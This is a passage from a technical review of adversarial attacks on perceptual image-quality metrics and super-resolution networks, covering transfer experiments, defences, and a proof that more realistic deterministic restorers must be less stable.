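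An attacker may not know which metric a service uses. To test this case, Ghildyal and Liu computed perturbations on LPIPS with AlexNet and tried them on eighteen other metrics and variants, including five older formulas such as SSIM. They mainly used stAdv, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. It reversed 4,658 of LPIPS's correct results. After they removed every image with a noticeable change, 2,726 remained for the transfer test.

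Warping alone reversed 2 to 31 per cent of the other metrics' correct answers. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised the range to 10 to 43 per cent. LPIPS with VGG was the most affected, at 43 per cent, unsurprisingly, since it shares its formula and calibration data with the source metric. The figure was 12 per cent for pixel distance and 26 per cent for SSIM. On average, the older formulas were more robust than the learned metrics.

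E-LPIPS was among the eighteen. Ghildyal and Liu tested it only in this way and did not run an attack on its own gradients. The results are mixed:

- The warp alone reversed 21 per cent of its correct answers, against 6 per cent for LPIPS with VGG.
- With the 20 PGD steps added, the order changed to 33 per cent against 43.
- On PieAPP, PGD perturbations without the warp reversed 1.4 per cent, against 11.4.

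The 21 per cent is odd because ten steps of PGD without any warp gave the same figure. A rate that hardly depends on the attack suggests that some of the reversals have another cause. E-LPIPS averages over random draws, so with too few draws its ranking could change by chance. Testing random noise of the same strength would separate the two explanations.

Low transfer is also weak evidence of robustness. The combined attack, which used perturbations generated on LPIPS, reversed only 11 per cent of WaDIQaM-FR's correct answers, one of the best results among the learned metrics. Yet PGD with access to WaDIQaM-FR's weights had reversed nearly all of them. The evidence for E-LPIPS is better because Kettunen and colleagues' own attacks used full knowledge of the metric, but they covered only 30 images.

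### LPIPS as a yardstick today

Newer metrics are also vulnerable. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, tested several metrics on KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 distorted images with human quality ratings. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when a metric puts the images in the same order as people do and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For LPIPS, it fell from 0.893 on clean images to 0.542 under the one-step attack, with a budget of 8/255, and to 0.239 under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. It also fell from 0.938 to 0.269 for TOPIQ, a more recent and more accurate metric, and from 0.954 to 0.350 for their own BiRQA before any training against attacks.

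Gushchin and colleagues also connect these figures to training, citing earlier work in which using a vulnerable metric as a loss for image restoration lowered the real quality of the images or left visible artefacts.

Researchers who attack classifiers also use LPIPS to show that their perturbations are hard to see, and some replace the usual pixel budget with a limit on LPIPS. Kettunen and colleagues' first attack gives a reason for caution, since it shows that images within a small LPIPS distance can look very different. However, Ghildyal and Liu cite a finding by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that LPIPS correlates well with human opinion on adversarial examples. The two results are compatible because LPIPS can match human judgement on perturbations designed to fool a classifier but not on those designed to fool LPIPS itself. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*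 (2026) reports nine measures of visibility and quality, including LPIPS, DISTS and PSNR, because such measures can disagree on adversarial images and an attacker can optimise against each of them.

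## Attacking super-resolution networks at their input

The attacks on LPIPS targeted the loss network. That network is used only during training, so an attacker facing a trained super-resolution network instead perturbs the small input image to degrade the enlarged output. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran what they believe was the first study of adversarial attacks on super-resolution itself. All the networks they tested were vulnerable, including those trained without perceptual loss.

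### The attack and the networks

Let $X_0$ be the small image, $X$ its perturbed version and $f$ the super-resolution network. The attacker maximises the change in the enlarged output,

$$\mathcal{L}(X,X_0)=\|f(X)-f(X_0)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|X-X_0\|_\infty\le\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker doesn't need the true high-resolution image, because the network's own output for the clean input serves as the reference. The update is a PGD step of size $\alpha/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps:

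$$\tilde{X}_{n+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\left(X_n+\frac{\alpha}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla\mathcal{L}(X_n,X_0)\right)\right).$$

The attack clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, then applies the usual projection back to the budget. Choi and colleagues used 50 steps and budgets from 1/255 to 32/255.

As written, the search starts at the clean image, where the gradient gives no direction, so working code has to start from a slightly perturbed copy. With fifty steps of $\alpha/50$, a pixel reaches its limit of $\alpha$ only if every step moves it in the same direction, so most pixels stay well below that limit.

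Choi and colleagues attacked eight networks that enlarge images by a factor of 4, using weights published by the networks' designers. They took test images from Set5, Set14 and BSD100, three standard collections of 5, 14 and 100 images. The table gives the results on BSD100 at a budget of 8/255. The PSNR compares the output for the attacked image with the output for the clean image, so it would be infinite if the perturbation did not change the output.

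| Network | Parameters | Convolutional layers | GAN loss in training | Output PSNR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 43.1 million | 69 | no | 16.14 dB |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 million | 37 | no | 19.19 dB |
| RCAN | 15.6 million | 815 | no | 15.89 dB |
| RRDB | 16.7 million | 351 | no | 14.59 dB |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 million | 351 | yes | 9.57 dB |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 million | 95 | yes | 15.02 dB |
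| CARN | 1.1 million | 34 | no | 19.40 dB |
| CARN-M | 0.3 million | 43 | no | 26.66 dB |

### How much the networks magnify a perturbation

For EDSR on Set5, at the same budget, the attacked inputs had a PSNR of 41.37 decibels against the originals, while the outputs fell to 17.05 decibels. These values correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 36 brightness levels out of 255, so the network magnified the perturbation roughly sixteenfold. The attacked inputs looked unchanged, but most networks produced outputs covered in ripples that resemble fingerprints. ESRGAN's outputs were damaged all over.

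Bicubic interpolation, a standard formula for resizing images, was far more robust. It computes each new pixel as a fixed weighted average of 16 nearby input pixels. The weights sum to 1 and the negative ones are small, so the largest change in the output is always less than twice the largest change in the input. But bicubic interpolation can't restore fine detail, which is why people train networks for super-resolution. A network has to turn faint cues in the small image into sharp edges and texture, and a perturbation can imitate those cues.

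Larger networks tended to degrade more. EDSR-baseline, a smaller version of EDSR, retained about 3 decibels more than the full network, and CARN-M, the smallest of the eight, retained the most. The trend is loose, though, since RCAN has almost twelve times as many layers as EDSR and did about as badly, while RRDB did worse than EDSR despite having well under half the parameters.

Choi and colleagues attribute much of the damage to perturbations spreading inside a network. A convolution computes each value from a neighbourhood, so every additional layer lets a pixel influence a wider area. To measure this, they perturbed only a central region half the image's width and height, and calculated PSNR only outside it. The damage was milder, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same. ESRGAN's PSNR outside the perturbed region fell below 30 decibels in every case except the smallest perturbation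 budget on Set5.

They also estimated vulnerability without running an attack. If every pixel can change by at most $\alpha$, the damage can grow by at most about $\alpha\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_1$, that is, $\alpha$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Choi and colleagues added 1,024 random perturbations to each image, calculated this sum for each one and kept the largest:

$$b=\max_i\ \left\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(X_0+\Delta^{(i)},X_0)\right\|_1 .$$

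The index $b$ estimates a local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change near that image. It correlated strongly with the measured damage, both across networks and across images enlarged by the same network, and ESRGAN had the highest values. Some correlation was expected because the attack follows the same gradient that the index is based on. The result also fits Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, in which many tiny input changes add up because they all push the output in the same direction.

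### ESRGAN and RRDB

The table's comparison of RRDB and ESRGAN bears directly on perceptual losses because the two networks have exactly the same architecture. RRDB is trained for low pixel error, while ESRGAN's training adds a perceptual loss on VGG features and a GAN loss to get sharper, more natural texture. Under attack, RRDB's output fell to 14.59 decibels and ESRGAN's to 9.57. This 5-decibel gap means that ESRGAN's squared error was about three times RRDB's.

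The comparison rules out architecture as the cause, but it doesn't show that the VGG loss is responsible. ESRGAN's training adds both a VGG loss and a GAN loss, and either could have produced the sensitivity. Choi and colleagues point to the GAN, arguing that networks trained with one tend to generate sharper textures and so turn small perturbations into unwanted texture.

PSNR may also exaggerate the difference. If a perturbation slightly shifts the blades of grass in a network's output but leaves them equally sharp, a viewer might find both images fine, but the pixel error would be large. A network that renders the same grass as a green blur has less texture to misplace, so the same perturbation would lower its PSNR less. This could account for some of the 5-decibel difference.

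But this can't explain the whole fall in PSNR. A PSNR of 9.57 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 85 brightness levels, and replacing a photograph with a flat grey of the same average brightness usually produces a smaller error. The published examples also show obvious damage rather than rearranged detail. The natural next test would be to attack a version of ESRGAN trained with the VGG loss but no GAN loss, and to score the results with human ratings as well as PSNR.

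### The same comparison on reference-based networks

Networks that take two inputs provide more evidence on training objectives. A reference-based super-resolution network receives a small image and a sharp photograph of a similar subject, such as the same building, and copies texture from the photograph into the enlargement. *RefSR-Adv* (Dai and Jiang, 2026) perturbs only the photograph. The small image is unchanged, so checking its digital signature or hash does not reveal the attack.

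They used PGD with a random start, 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. Like Choi and colleagues, they maximised the distance between the attacked output and the clean one, but they scored the outputs against the true high-resolution image. They attacked four networks. MASA is convolutional, TTSR and DATSR are transformers, and SSMTF uses Mamba, a newer architecture that processes an image as a long sequence. They tested two versions of each network, one trained on pixel error alone and one trained on pixel error, a VGG perceptual loss and a GAN loss. The table shows how much quality each version lost on CUFED5, a collection of 126 groups of images.

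| Network | PSNR lost, all three losses | PSNR lost, pixel loss only | SSIM lost, all three losses | SSIM lost, pixel loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 3.56 dB | 3.44 dB | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| MASA | 4.96 dB | 2.80 dB | 0.145 | 0.059 |
| DATSR | 10.64 dB | 10.14 dB | 0.360 | 0.287 |
| SSMTF | 9.25 dB | 9.46 dB | 0.281 | 0.226 |

The version with all three losses generally degraded more, and the same pattern appeared in two other collections. SSMTF appears to be an exception when measured by PSNR. Dai and Jiang suggest that Mamba accumulates small errors along its sequence and that the VGG and GAN losses dampen this effect.

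SSMTF's pixel-loss version may lose more decibels under attack because it starts with a better score. PSNR is logarithmic, so a network that starts closer to the truth loses more decibels from the same added error. On CUFED5, the pixel-loss version scores higher than the version with all three losses both before the attack (28.77 decibels against 28.13) and after it (19.31 against 18.88). The attack adds about 10 per cent more squared error to the version with all three losses on CUFED5, and about 1 per cent more on the other two collections. SSIM also falls further for the versions with all three losses in all twelve pairings of network and collection.

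So the ESRGAN result was probably not specific to that network, although the VGG and GAN losses were again used together. The size of the effect varies a lot. MASA lost nearly twice as many decibels with the additional losses, while DATSR lost only half a decibel more.

How a network processes its reference affected robustness more than its training objective did. TTSR and MASA shrink the reference photograph at one stage, which averages away much of a fine-grained perturbation. DATSR and SSMTF use it at full resolution to recover more detail, and they lost two to three times as many decibels under attack. Random noise of the same nominal strength in the reference caused a loss of at most 0.20 decibels, so these networks are not equally sensitive to all disturbances.

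Dai and Jiang also report that the attack does more harm when the reference closely resembles the small image, which they attribute to the networks' heavy reliance on good references. For DATSR, the attack lowered output quality by 10.64 decibels with the most similar references and by 8.63 with the least similar. This gives the claim some support, but less than those two figures suggest, because most of the difference comes from the clean outputs, which drop by about 1.6 decibels when the reference is a poor match. The attacked outputs improve by only 0.44, from 17.12 to 17.56.

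### Transfer between super-resolution networks

All the attacks described so far used the target network's weights. To test attacks without them, Choi and colleagues computed perturbations on each of their eight networks and applied them to the inputs of the other seven, on BSD100 at 8/255. The table shows some of the results, again as the PSNR between the clean and attacked outputs.

| Perturbation computed on | ESRGAN | RRDB | RCAN | CARN | CARN-M |
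|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 9.57 | 24.46 | 28.59 | 33.30 | 36.56 |
| RRDB | 15.86 | 14.59 | 25.31 | 32.91 | 38.11 |
| RCAN | 18.94 | 29.74 | 15.89 | 35.57 | 40.46 |
| CARN | 15.24 | 22.15 | 23.83 | 19.40 | 33.51 |
| CARN-M | 16.27 | 26.77 | 27.20 | 28.20 | 26.66 |

Perturbations made for one network can also damage others, but the effect varies. Those from every source network badly damaged ESRGAN, lowering its outputs to between 15 and 19 decibels, about as low as most other networks fell when attacked with full knowledge of their weights. Perturbations from the seven other networks barely affected CARN-M. Its outputs stayed at or above 33.5 decibels, and Choi and colleagues treat images above 30 decibels as visually identical.

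Transfer between two networks also depends on which one the perturbation was computed on. A perturbation computed on CARN lowered RCAN to 23.83 decibels, while one computed on RCAN left CARN at 35.57. Of the eight networks, CARN and EDSR-baseline produced the perturbations that transferred best, and RCAN produced those that transferred worst. Choi and colleagues suspect that RCAN reconstructs texture differently from the other networks, so a perturbation fitted to it works less well on them.

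Although RRDB shares ESRGAN's architecture, its perturbations did no more harm to ESRGAN than those from CARN, a much smaller and differently built network. ESRGAN may therefore react strongly to almost any fine-grained pattern. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how much of the damage to ESRGAN comes from transfer in the strict sense and how much from general sensitivity, but Choi and colleagues do not report one.

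### One perturbation for many images, and outputs chosen by the attacker

An attacker can also prepare a single perturbation in advance and add it to any image. Choi and colleagues computed such universal perturbations by cropping a collection of images to the same size and maximising the average damage across them. The universal attack was slightly weaker than one tailored to each image and changed the inputs slightly more, but it still produced clear artefacts in RCAN's outputs at a budget of only 4/255. The perturbation computed on BSD100 also worked on unseen images from Set14.

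Damage of this kind is at least visible in the output. A targeted attack can be harder to notice, because the attacker chooses what the enlarged picture should show. Instead of increasing the distance from the clean output, the update decreases the distance to a target image $X^*$:

$$\tilde{X}_{n+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\left(X_n-\frac{\alpha}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla\mathcal{L}(X_n,X^*)\right)\right).$$

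Here the loss compares the network's output with the target at full resolution. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two pictures, with a budget of 16/255. For the first, they used neighbouring frames from a video of a man. When 4PP-EUSR enlarged the attacked frame, his open eyes looked half closed, and 10 of 20 observers saw them as closed. For the second, they made ESRGAN turn the number 87 on a scorecard into 89, and all 20 observers read 89.

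Two demonstrations are too few to estimate a success rate, and in both cases the target differed from the original only in a small area. But they show that super-resolution can produce a clean-looking error in the detail that someone enlarged the picture to read. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical imaging, where imperceptible changes to MR images cause a reconstruction network to produce hallucinated features.

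### Networks that enlarge by any factor

Each network in Choi and colleagues' study enlarges images by one fixed factor, but newer designs handle any factor with a single set of weights. The best-known, LIIF, encodes the small image as a grid of features $Z$. A small network $f_\theta$ then computes the colour $s=f_\theta(Z,x)$ at any coordinate $x$, including points between the original pixels. To enlarge an image thirtyfold in each direction, LIIF computes 900 colours for every input pixel.

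The earlier attack takes a lot of computation here because it needs the complete enlarged image at every step. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) avoided this by dividing the image into one block per input pixel and comparing the clean and attacked colours at a few random coordinates in each block. Four coordinates per block gave almost the full effect. The amount of computation no longer depends on the enlargement factor, and the same perturbation damages the output at every factor.

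For LIIF on BSD100, with a budget of 8/255, the attacked inputs had a PSNR of 38.36 decibels. Output PSNR fell to 17.85 decibels at 2× enlargement, 16.62 at 4× and 17.75 at 30×. The older attack, run at 4×, reached 16.37, so sampling weakened the attack very little. Output PSNR fell further for CiaoSR, a later network that uses attention, to 12.35 decibels at 4×, but its inputs had changed nearly twice as much, so the two results are not directly comparable.

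The attack degrades the output even when the network barely enlarges the image. LIIF's output fell to 27.10 decibels at a factor of 1.01, which adds only a pixel or so to each side of a small image, and to 19.15 decibels at a factor of 1.5. The network must therefore amplify the perturbation mostly through how it processes the image, not through the pixels it adds.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether PSNR reflects what people see. They showed 60 participants ten pairs of small images, each pair with one clean and one attacked image, and ten pairs of their enlargements. For the small images, 44 per cent of answers were "can't decide", and the rest split almost evenly. For the enlargements, 84 per cent of answers preferred the clean version and 12 per cent the attacked one. This clear preference answers part of the objection to PSNR, since a harmless rearrangement of texture would not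 produce it. However, the objection is most pressing for the gap between networks trained with and without a GAN loss, which the survey doesn't address.

To make perturbations transfer better between networks, Huang and colleagues added a term that increases the colour difference between neighbouring coordinates. This adds fine detail, which is hard for all such networks to reconstruct. The term improved transfer in every pairing of five networks at 4×, but only by 0.03 to 0.60 decibels. With it, perturbations computed on LIIF lowered the other four networks' scores to between 23 and 27 decibels, much less damage than a direct attack causes.

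This limits a use that Huang and colleagues propose for their method. A picture agency could perturb its free low-resolution previews so that anyone who enlarges them gets a spoiled image. The agency wouldn't know which network a copier would use, so the protection would depend on the perturbation transferring between networks.

### Defences

Choi and colleagues tested two simple defenses on EDSR. Shrinking the attacked image by one pixel and resizing it back raised the output's PSNR from 16.14 to 25.01 decibels. Enlarging several flipped and rotated copies and averaging the results raised it to 23.47. Both defenses disturb a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions, much as the random transformations in E-LPIPS do. But the experiment used perturbations computed against the undefended network. An attacker who knows about the resizing or averaging can include it in the gradient calculation,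 and the experiment doesn't show how much protection would remain.

Yue, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, built a more elaborate defence on the observation that perturbations consist largely of very fine patterns. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. Yue and colleagues always keep the coarse waves and randomly delete some of the fine ones. A wave at position $(u,v)$ has the relative frequency

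$$r_{(u,v)}=\frac{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}{r_{max}},$$

which runs from 0 for the average colour to 1 for the finest pattern. Waves below a cutoff, drawn at random between 0.43 and 0.5, always survive. Above the cutoff, the finer the wave, the more likely its deletion. (The printed formula has the probability the other way round and would preserve the finest waves most often, which contradicts the paper's own explanation and is probably a slip.)

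Deleting high-frequency components also removes real detail from clean images. Yue and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to recognise attacked images from their frequencies. The network skips the deletion when the classifier labels an image clean. They inserted the random masks at several points in CDC, a network for photographs with real camera blur, and then used adversarial training with a two-step attack.

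They tested the result on 100 photographs from RealSR, a set of image pairs taken with the same lens at different focal lengths. The attack used ten steps and a budget of 8/255. They measured PSNR against the true sharp photograph, so even a perfect defence would score only about 29 decibels, and the figures are not comparable with those of Choi and colleagues.

| Version | Clean images | Attacked images |
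|---|---|---|
| CDC, undefended | 29.33 dB | 18.98 dB |
| With random masks | 28.56 dB | 23.97 dB |
| With adversarial training | 29.27 dB | 22.13 dB |
| With both | 28.45 dB | 26.73 dB |
| With both and the classifier | 29.30 dB | 26.88 dB |

Random masks and adversarial training each help, and together they recover most of the lost quality. The classifier adds almost nothing under attack, but it restores the quality of clean images. At this budget, the complete system scored 1.05 decibels higher than the best of four existing defences, which included JPEG compression and random resizing.

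It is uncertain how well the defense would hold against a better-informed attacker. Yue and colleagues describe the test as white-box, but they don't report an attack that averages its gradients over many random masks. They also left the classifier out of the attacks used in adversarial training. A perturbation with frequencies close to those of a natural image might cause the classifier to switch the masks off, and the version without masks reached only 22.13 decibels.

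Huang and colleagues took a lighter approach and fine-tuned LIIF on 8,000 clean images and 100 attacked ones. This lowered the gradient-based vulnerability index from 0.1645 to 0.1225, while fine-tuning on clean images alone left it at 0.1642. Quality on clean images rose by less than 0.01 decibels at 4×. Huang and colleagues don't report PSNR for the fine-tuned network under attack, so the practical benefit is unknown.

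*The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) hides the attack in the super-resolution network's weights, rather than its input, to mislead a later classifier. Cleaning the input would not remove this attack.

### Diffusion-based super-resolution

Many recent super-resolution systems are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing random noise in several steps. There is little evidence about attacks on their inputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a systematic review, found only three papers on attacking super-resolution of any kind. Dai and Jiang excluded diffusion models from their study because these models involve randomness, unlike networks that always return the same output for the same input.

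*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) offers an indirect argument that diffusion-based upscalers may be more robust than conventional ones. It uses ResShift, a diffusion-based upscaler, to clean images perturbed to fool a classifier. According to the paper, conventional upscalers build directly on the pixels and features of the small image and can carry a perturbation into the enlargement, while a diffusion model ties the enlargement less closely to the small image. But those perturbations target the classifier, so resistance to them doesn't show that ResShift would withstand a perturbation computed against ResShift itself.

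A direct test would have to account for the randomness in both the attack and the scoring. The attacker would need to average gradients over many noise draws, since a perturbation fitted to one draw may fail on the next. Because two runs on the same clean image already differ, the score would need to measure only the damage beyond that difference.

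## Why realistic restoration costs robustness

Choi and colleagues blamed the GAN loss for making ESRGAN more fragile than RRDB, which has the same architecture. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023) give a more general explanation in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*. They prove that if a restoration program always returns the same output for the same input, it must become more sensitive to small input changes as its outputs become more realistic and more faithful to the input. This holds for any architecture and training loss.

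### Realism and consistency in one number

The theorem is about restoring an original image $X$ from a degraded version $Y$. The degradation, which could be shrinking, blur, compression or noise, loses information, so several different originals could have produced the same $Y$. A restorer $f$ takes $Y$ and returns the estimate $\hat X=f(Y)$.

A good estimate looks real, which Ohayon and colleagues take to mean that the outputs as a whole have the same statistical distribution as real images. It should also be consistent with the input, so in super-resolution, shrinking the output should give back the small image. Neither property is enough alone, because a program that ignores its input and returns a random real photograph is perfectly realistic but useless, and a blurred enlargement can be perfectly consistent without looking real.

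The joint perceptual index covers both by comparing pairs. It is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of true pairs $(X,Y)$ and that of restored pairs $(\hat X,Y)$:

$$W_p(p_{X,Y},p_{\hat X,Y})=\inf\left(\mathbb{E}\left\|(X_1,Y_1)-(X_2,Y_2)\right\|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $(X_1,Y_1)$ is a true pair, $(X_2,Y_2)$ is a restored pair, and the infimum runs over all ways of matching true pairs with restored ones. For $p=1$, the index is the average distance between matched pairs under the best matching. It is zero only if the outputs are perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent.

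### A coin-flip illustration

In an illustrative example that is not from the paper, the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the true value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the input.

The restorer with the lowest squared error always outputs 0. It is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can change its output. But the true value is never 0, and every possible value is a distance of 1 from 0, so the joint perceptual index is 1.

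A realistic restorer has to output +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and mix the two finely. Suppose it divides the input range into $2k$ equal intervals and alternates between the two outputs. The index is then $1/(4k)$, which falls as $k$ grows because even a short stretch of inputs contains both outputs in nearly equal amounts. The output is still wrong half of the time, so the mean squared error is 2, twice that of always outputting 0.

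A function with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot jump from +1 to −1, so it needs a ramp at each boundary, where it returns values between them that never occur. The ramps must shrink faster than the intervals, or they take up a fixed share of the inputs and the index does not approach zero. With ramps of width $1/(4k^2)$, the index is about $1/(2k)$ and the slope on each ramp is $8k^2$. For $k=10$, the index is about 0.05 and the slope is 800. For $k=100$, the index is about 0.005 and the slope is 80,000.

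The slope can grow more slowly if the values between the extremes are also possible. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, where the restorer receives one and must output the other. A zigzag with $k$ full cycles between 0 and 1 has a slope of $2k$, and its distance from the true distribution is at most $1/(2k)$, so a slope ten times as steep lowers this bound tenfold.

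### The theorem and its proof

Let $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ be the restorer's Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, and let $W$ be its joint perceptual index. Suppose that the degradation loses information, and choose any upper limit $\gamma$ for $W$. Then there are positive constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ such that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{m_1}{\sqrt W}-m_2$$

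for every deterministic restorer whose index is at most $\gamma$. The constants depend on the images, the degradation and $\gamma$, but not on the restorer. As the index approaches zero, the bound grows to infinity.

The proof starts from an input that could have come from either of two separate groups of originals, each with a probability above some fixed level. Such inputs exist because the degradation loses information. Originals in different groups are at least a distance $\beta$ apart. In the coin-flip example, the groups are +1 and −1, and $\beta=2$.

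We now match the true pairs with the restored pairs as closely as possible. For $p=1$, the average distance between matched pairs is the index $W$. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $\sqrt W/t$ of the matches can be longer than $r=t\sqrt W$, for any $t>0$. If $t$ is large enough, fewer than half of the ambiguous inputs can have only long matches in the first group, and the same holds for the second. Some ambiguous input $y$ therefore has short matches in both groups.

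These matches supply two inputs, $y'$ and $y''$, each within $r$ of $y$. The output for $y'$ is within $r$ of an original in one group, and the output for $y''$ is within $r$ of an original in the other. So the inputs differ by at most $2r$, while the outputs differ by at least $\beta-2r$:

$$\frac{\|f(y')-f(y'')\|}{\|y'-y''\|}\ \ge\ \frac{\beta-2r}{2r}=\frac{\beta}{2t\sqrt W}-1 .$$

This has the form of the theorem, with $m_1=\beta/(2t)$ and $m_2=1$ when distances are Euclidean. The bound can be far from tight. In the coin-flip example, the slope grows as $1/W^2$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt W$ that the theorem requires.

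### Removing noise from a single number

Ohayon and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an original that is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The input is this number plus independent noise with the same distribution. They trained a small network to recover the original using a GAN loss in which the second network receives both the input and the output, so that the loss favors a low joint perceptual index. They also added a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on differences between the outputs for an input and a slightly shifted copy of it. As they lowered $\lambda$, the joint perceptual index fell and the network's measured slope rose. Without the penalty, the output zigzagged across the range of plausible originals.

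The same example shows why the theorem needs consistency as well as realism. The formula $\hat X=Y/\sqrt2$ gives outputs with exactly the right distribution, but its slope is only 0.71. Its mean squared error is 0.59, compared with 1 for drawing a random plausible original.

Ohayon and colleagues object that this formula does not separate the original from the noise. The part it removes, $Y-\hat X$, has a standard deviation of only 0.41 and is an exact multiple of the output, whereas the true noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the original. They also note that the formula is less accurate than random drawing for extreme inputs. By their equations, this happens beyond about ±3.4, where only 1.6 per cent of inputs fall. Someone who wants a stable, realistic estimate with a low average error might reasonably accept both defects.

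### Fourteen super-resolution networks

Ohayon and colleagues tested whether real networks follow the same pattern. They chose fourteen that enlarge images by a factor of 4, including ESRGAN, RRDB, Real-ESRGAN and two versions of SwinIR. The tests used three kinds of degradation and 100 test images from DIV2K, a standard collection of high-quality photographs.

For each image, they ran Choi and colleagues' attack with a budget of 1/255 and divided the size of the output change by the size of the input change. The average of this ratio over all images is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. They chose a small budget to keep the attacked images close to ordinary inputs, because the theorem covers only inputs that can actually occur.

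They estimated the joint perceptual index with a modified Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images in the features of Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. They cut the images into 46,500 pairs of patches, each with a 32 by 32 pixel input and the matching 128 by 128 pixel output. They then joined the features of the two patches in each pair and compared these joined features with those of true pairs.

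Under all three degradations, networks with a lower joint distance tended to magnify the perturbation more. The main plots leave out networks far from this trend. These outliers do not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum sensitivity and so allows a network to be both unrealistic and unstable. The pattern also held when Ohayon and colleagues replaced FID with precision (how many outputs resemble real images) or recall (how much of the variety of real images the outputs cover).

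The fourteen networks differ in architecture and training as well as in realism, so the trend does not establish that realism causes the instability. The theorem concerns only the steepest point of a network, but the measured ratio is an average over photographs, so the instability affects ordinary inputs too.

### Steering a face restorer

An unstable output can still be good, since the new image may be as realistic and as consistent with the input as the old one. Ohayon and colleagues argue that the instability becomes harmful when a decision depends on the output.

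They demonstrated this with GFPGAN, a deterministic network that restores faces. They shrank 1,000 portraits to 32 by 32 pixels, added noise, and had GFPGAN enlarge them to 512 by 512. The attack perturbed the small image to make a gender classifier label the enlargement "female", using a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. A different classifier then scored the results. For comparison, they trained RRDB on the same data with only a pixel loss, which gives blurrier faces. They also ran a similar attack to make the faces look older.

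| Measurement | GFPGAN | RRDB, pixel loss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled female, clean input | 63.3% | 59.1% |
| Labelled female, attacked input | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| Changed from male to female | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Changed from female to male | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Average predicted age, clean input | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Average predicted age, attacked input | 38.8 | 33.9 |

The classifier labelled 61.2 per cent of the original portraits female, and both networks produced a similar share from clean inputs. The attack on GFPGAN changed about a quarter of the "male" labels to "female" and almost none the other way.

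Ohayon and colleagues describe RRDB as robust to the gender attack, although 12.8 per cent of its labels changed, compared with 9.7 per cent of GFPGAN's. Most of RRDB's changes went against the attacker's aim, and the researchers suggest that the classifier may be close to undecided on some of these faces, so that small differences change the label in either direction. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can steer GFPGAN more easily, but it does not show that RRDB's labels are more stable. The age attack gives a clearer result, a rise of 6.5 years for GFPGAN and 3.9 for RRDB. The two networks also differ in architecture, so realism may not account for the whole gap.

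### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies equally to realism obtained from a perceptual loss, a GAN loss or any other method. It therefore offers one explanation for the gap between ESRGAN and RRDB, but it doesn't show which of ESRGAN's added losses is responsible. A VGG loss falls under the theorem only to the extent that it makes outputs more realistic and consistent. It could also make a network unstable by teaching it VGG's brittle patterns, but that would be a separate mechanism. The theorem doesn't cover style transfer as Johnson and colleagues train it, because there is no set of true originals for the restyled pictures to match.

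A large Lipschitz constant requires only one pair of nearby inputs with very different outputs. The proof also shows that such pairs lie near ambiguous inputs that have positive probability, but that probability could be tiny. The constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ are unknown for real photographs, and if the index is not small enough, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is trivial. The theorem therefore cannot predict how much damage an attack with a budget of 8/255 will do to a particular network.

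It also doesn't guarantee that restorers with unrealistic output are robust. In Choi and colleagues' tests, attacks badly degraded the output of EDSR, which was trained for low pixel error. In medical imaging, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* cites a study in which both neural networks and classical algorithms failed under perturbations tailored to them, and concludes that researchers have not yet agreed whether the classical algorithms are more stable.

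### Using the instability to see other possible originals

If a deterministic restorer has a low joint perceptual index, its outputs for inputs close to $y$ should resemble the different original images that could have produced $y$. Ohayon and colleagues used this property to explore the posterior distribution, which describes how likely each possible original is for a given input.

The first search was for a slight perturbation, within a budget of 8/255, that moved GFPGAN's output for a small face as far as possible from its ordinary output. Each later search moved the output away from all those found so far. The five resulting faces differed in hair texture, expression and apparent gender, yet all seemed to fit the same small image.

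This could warn a user that the input does not determine the details in the enlargement. It does not show how likely each alternative is, because the search looks for outputs that are far apart. Ohayon and colleagues present it as a demonstration and leave more rigorous methods for later work.

### Restorers that sample at random

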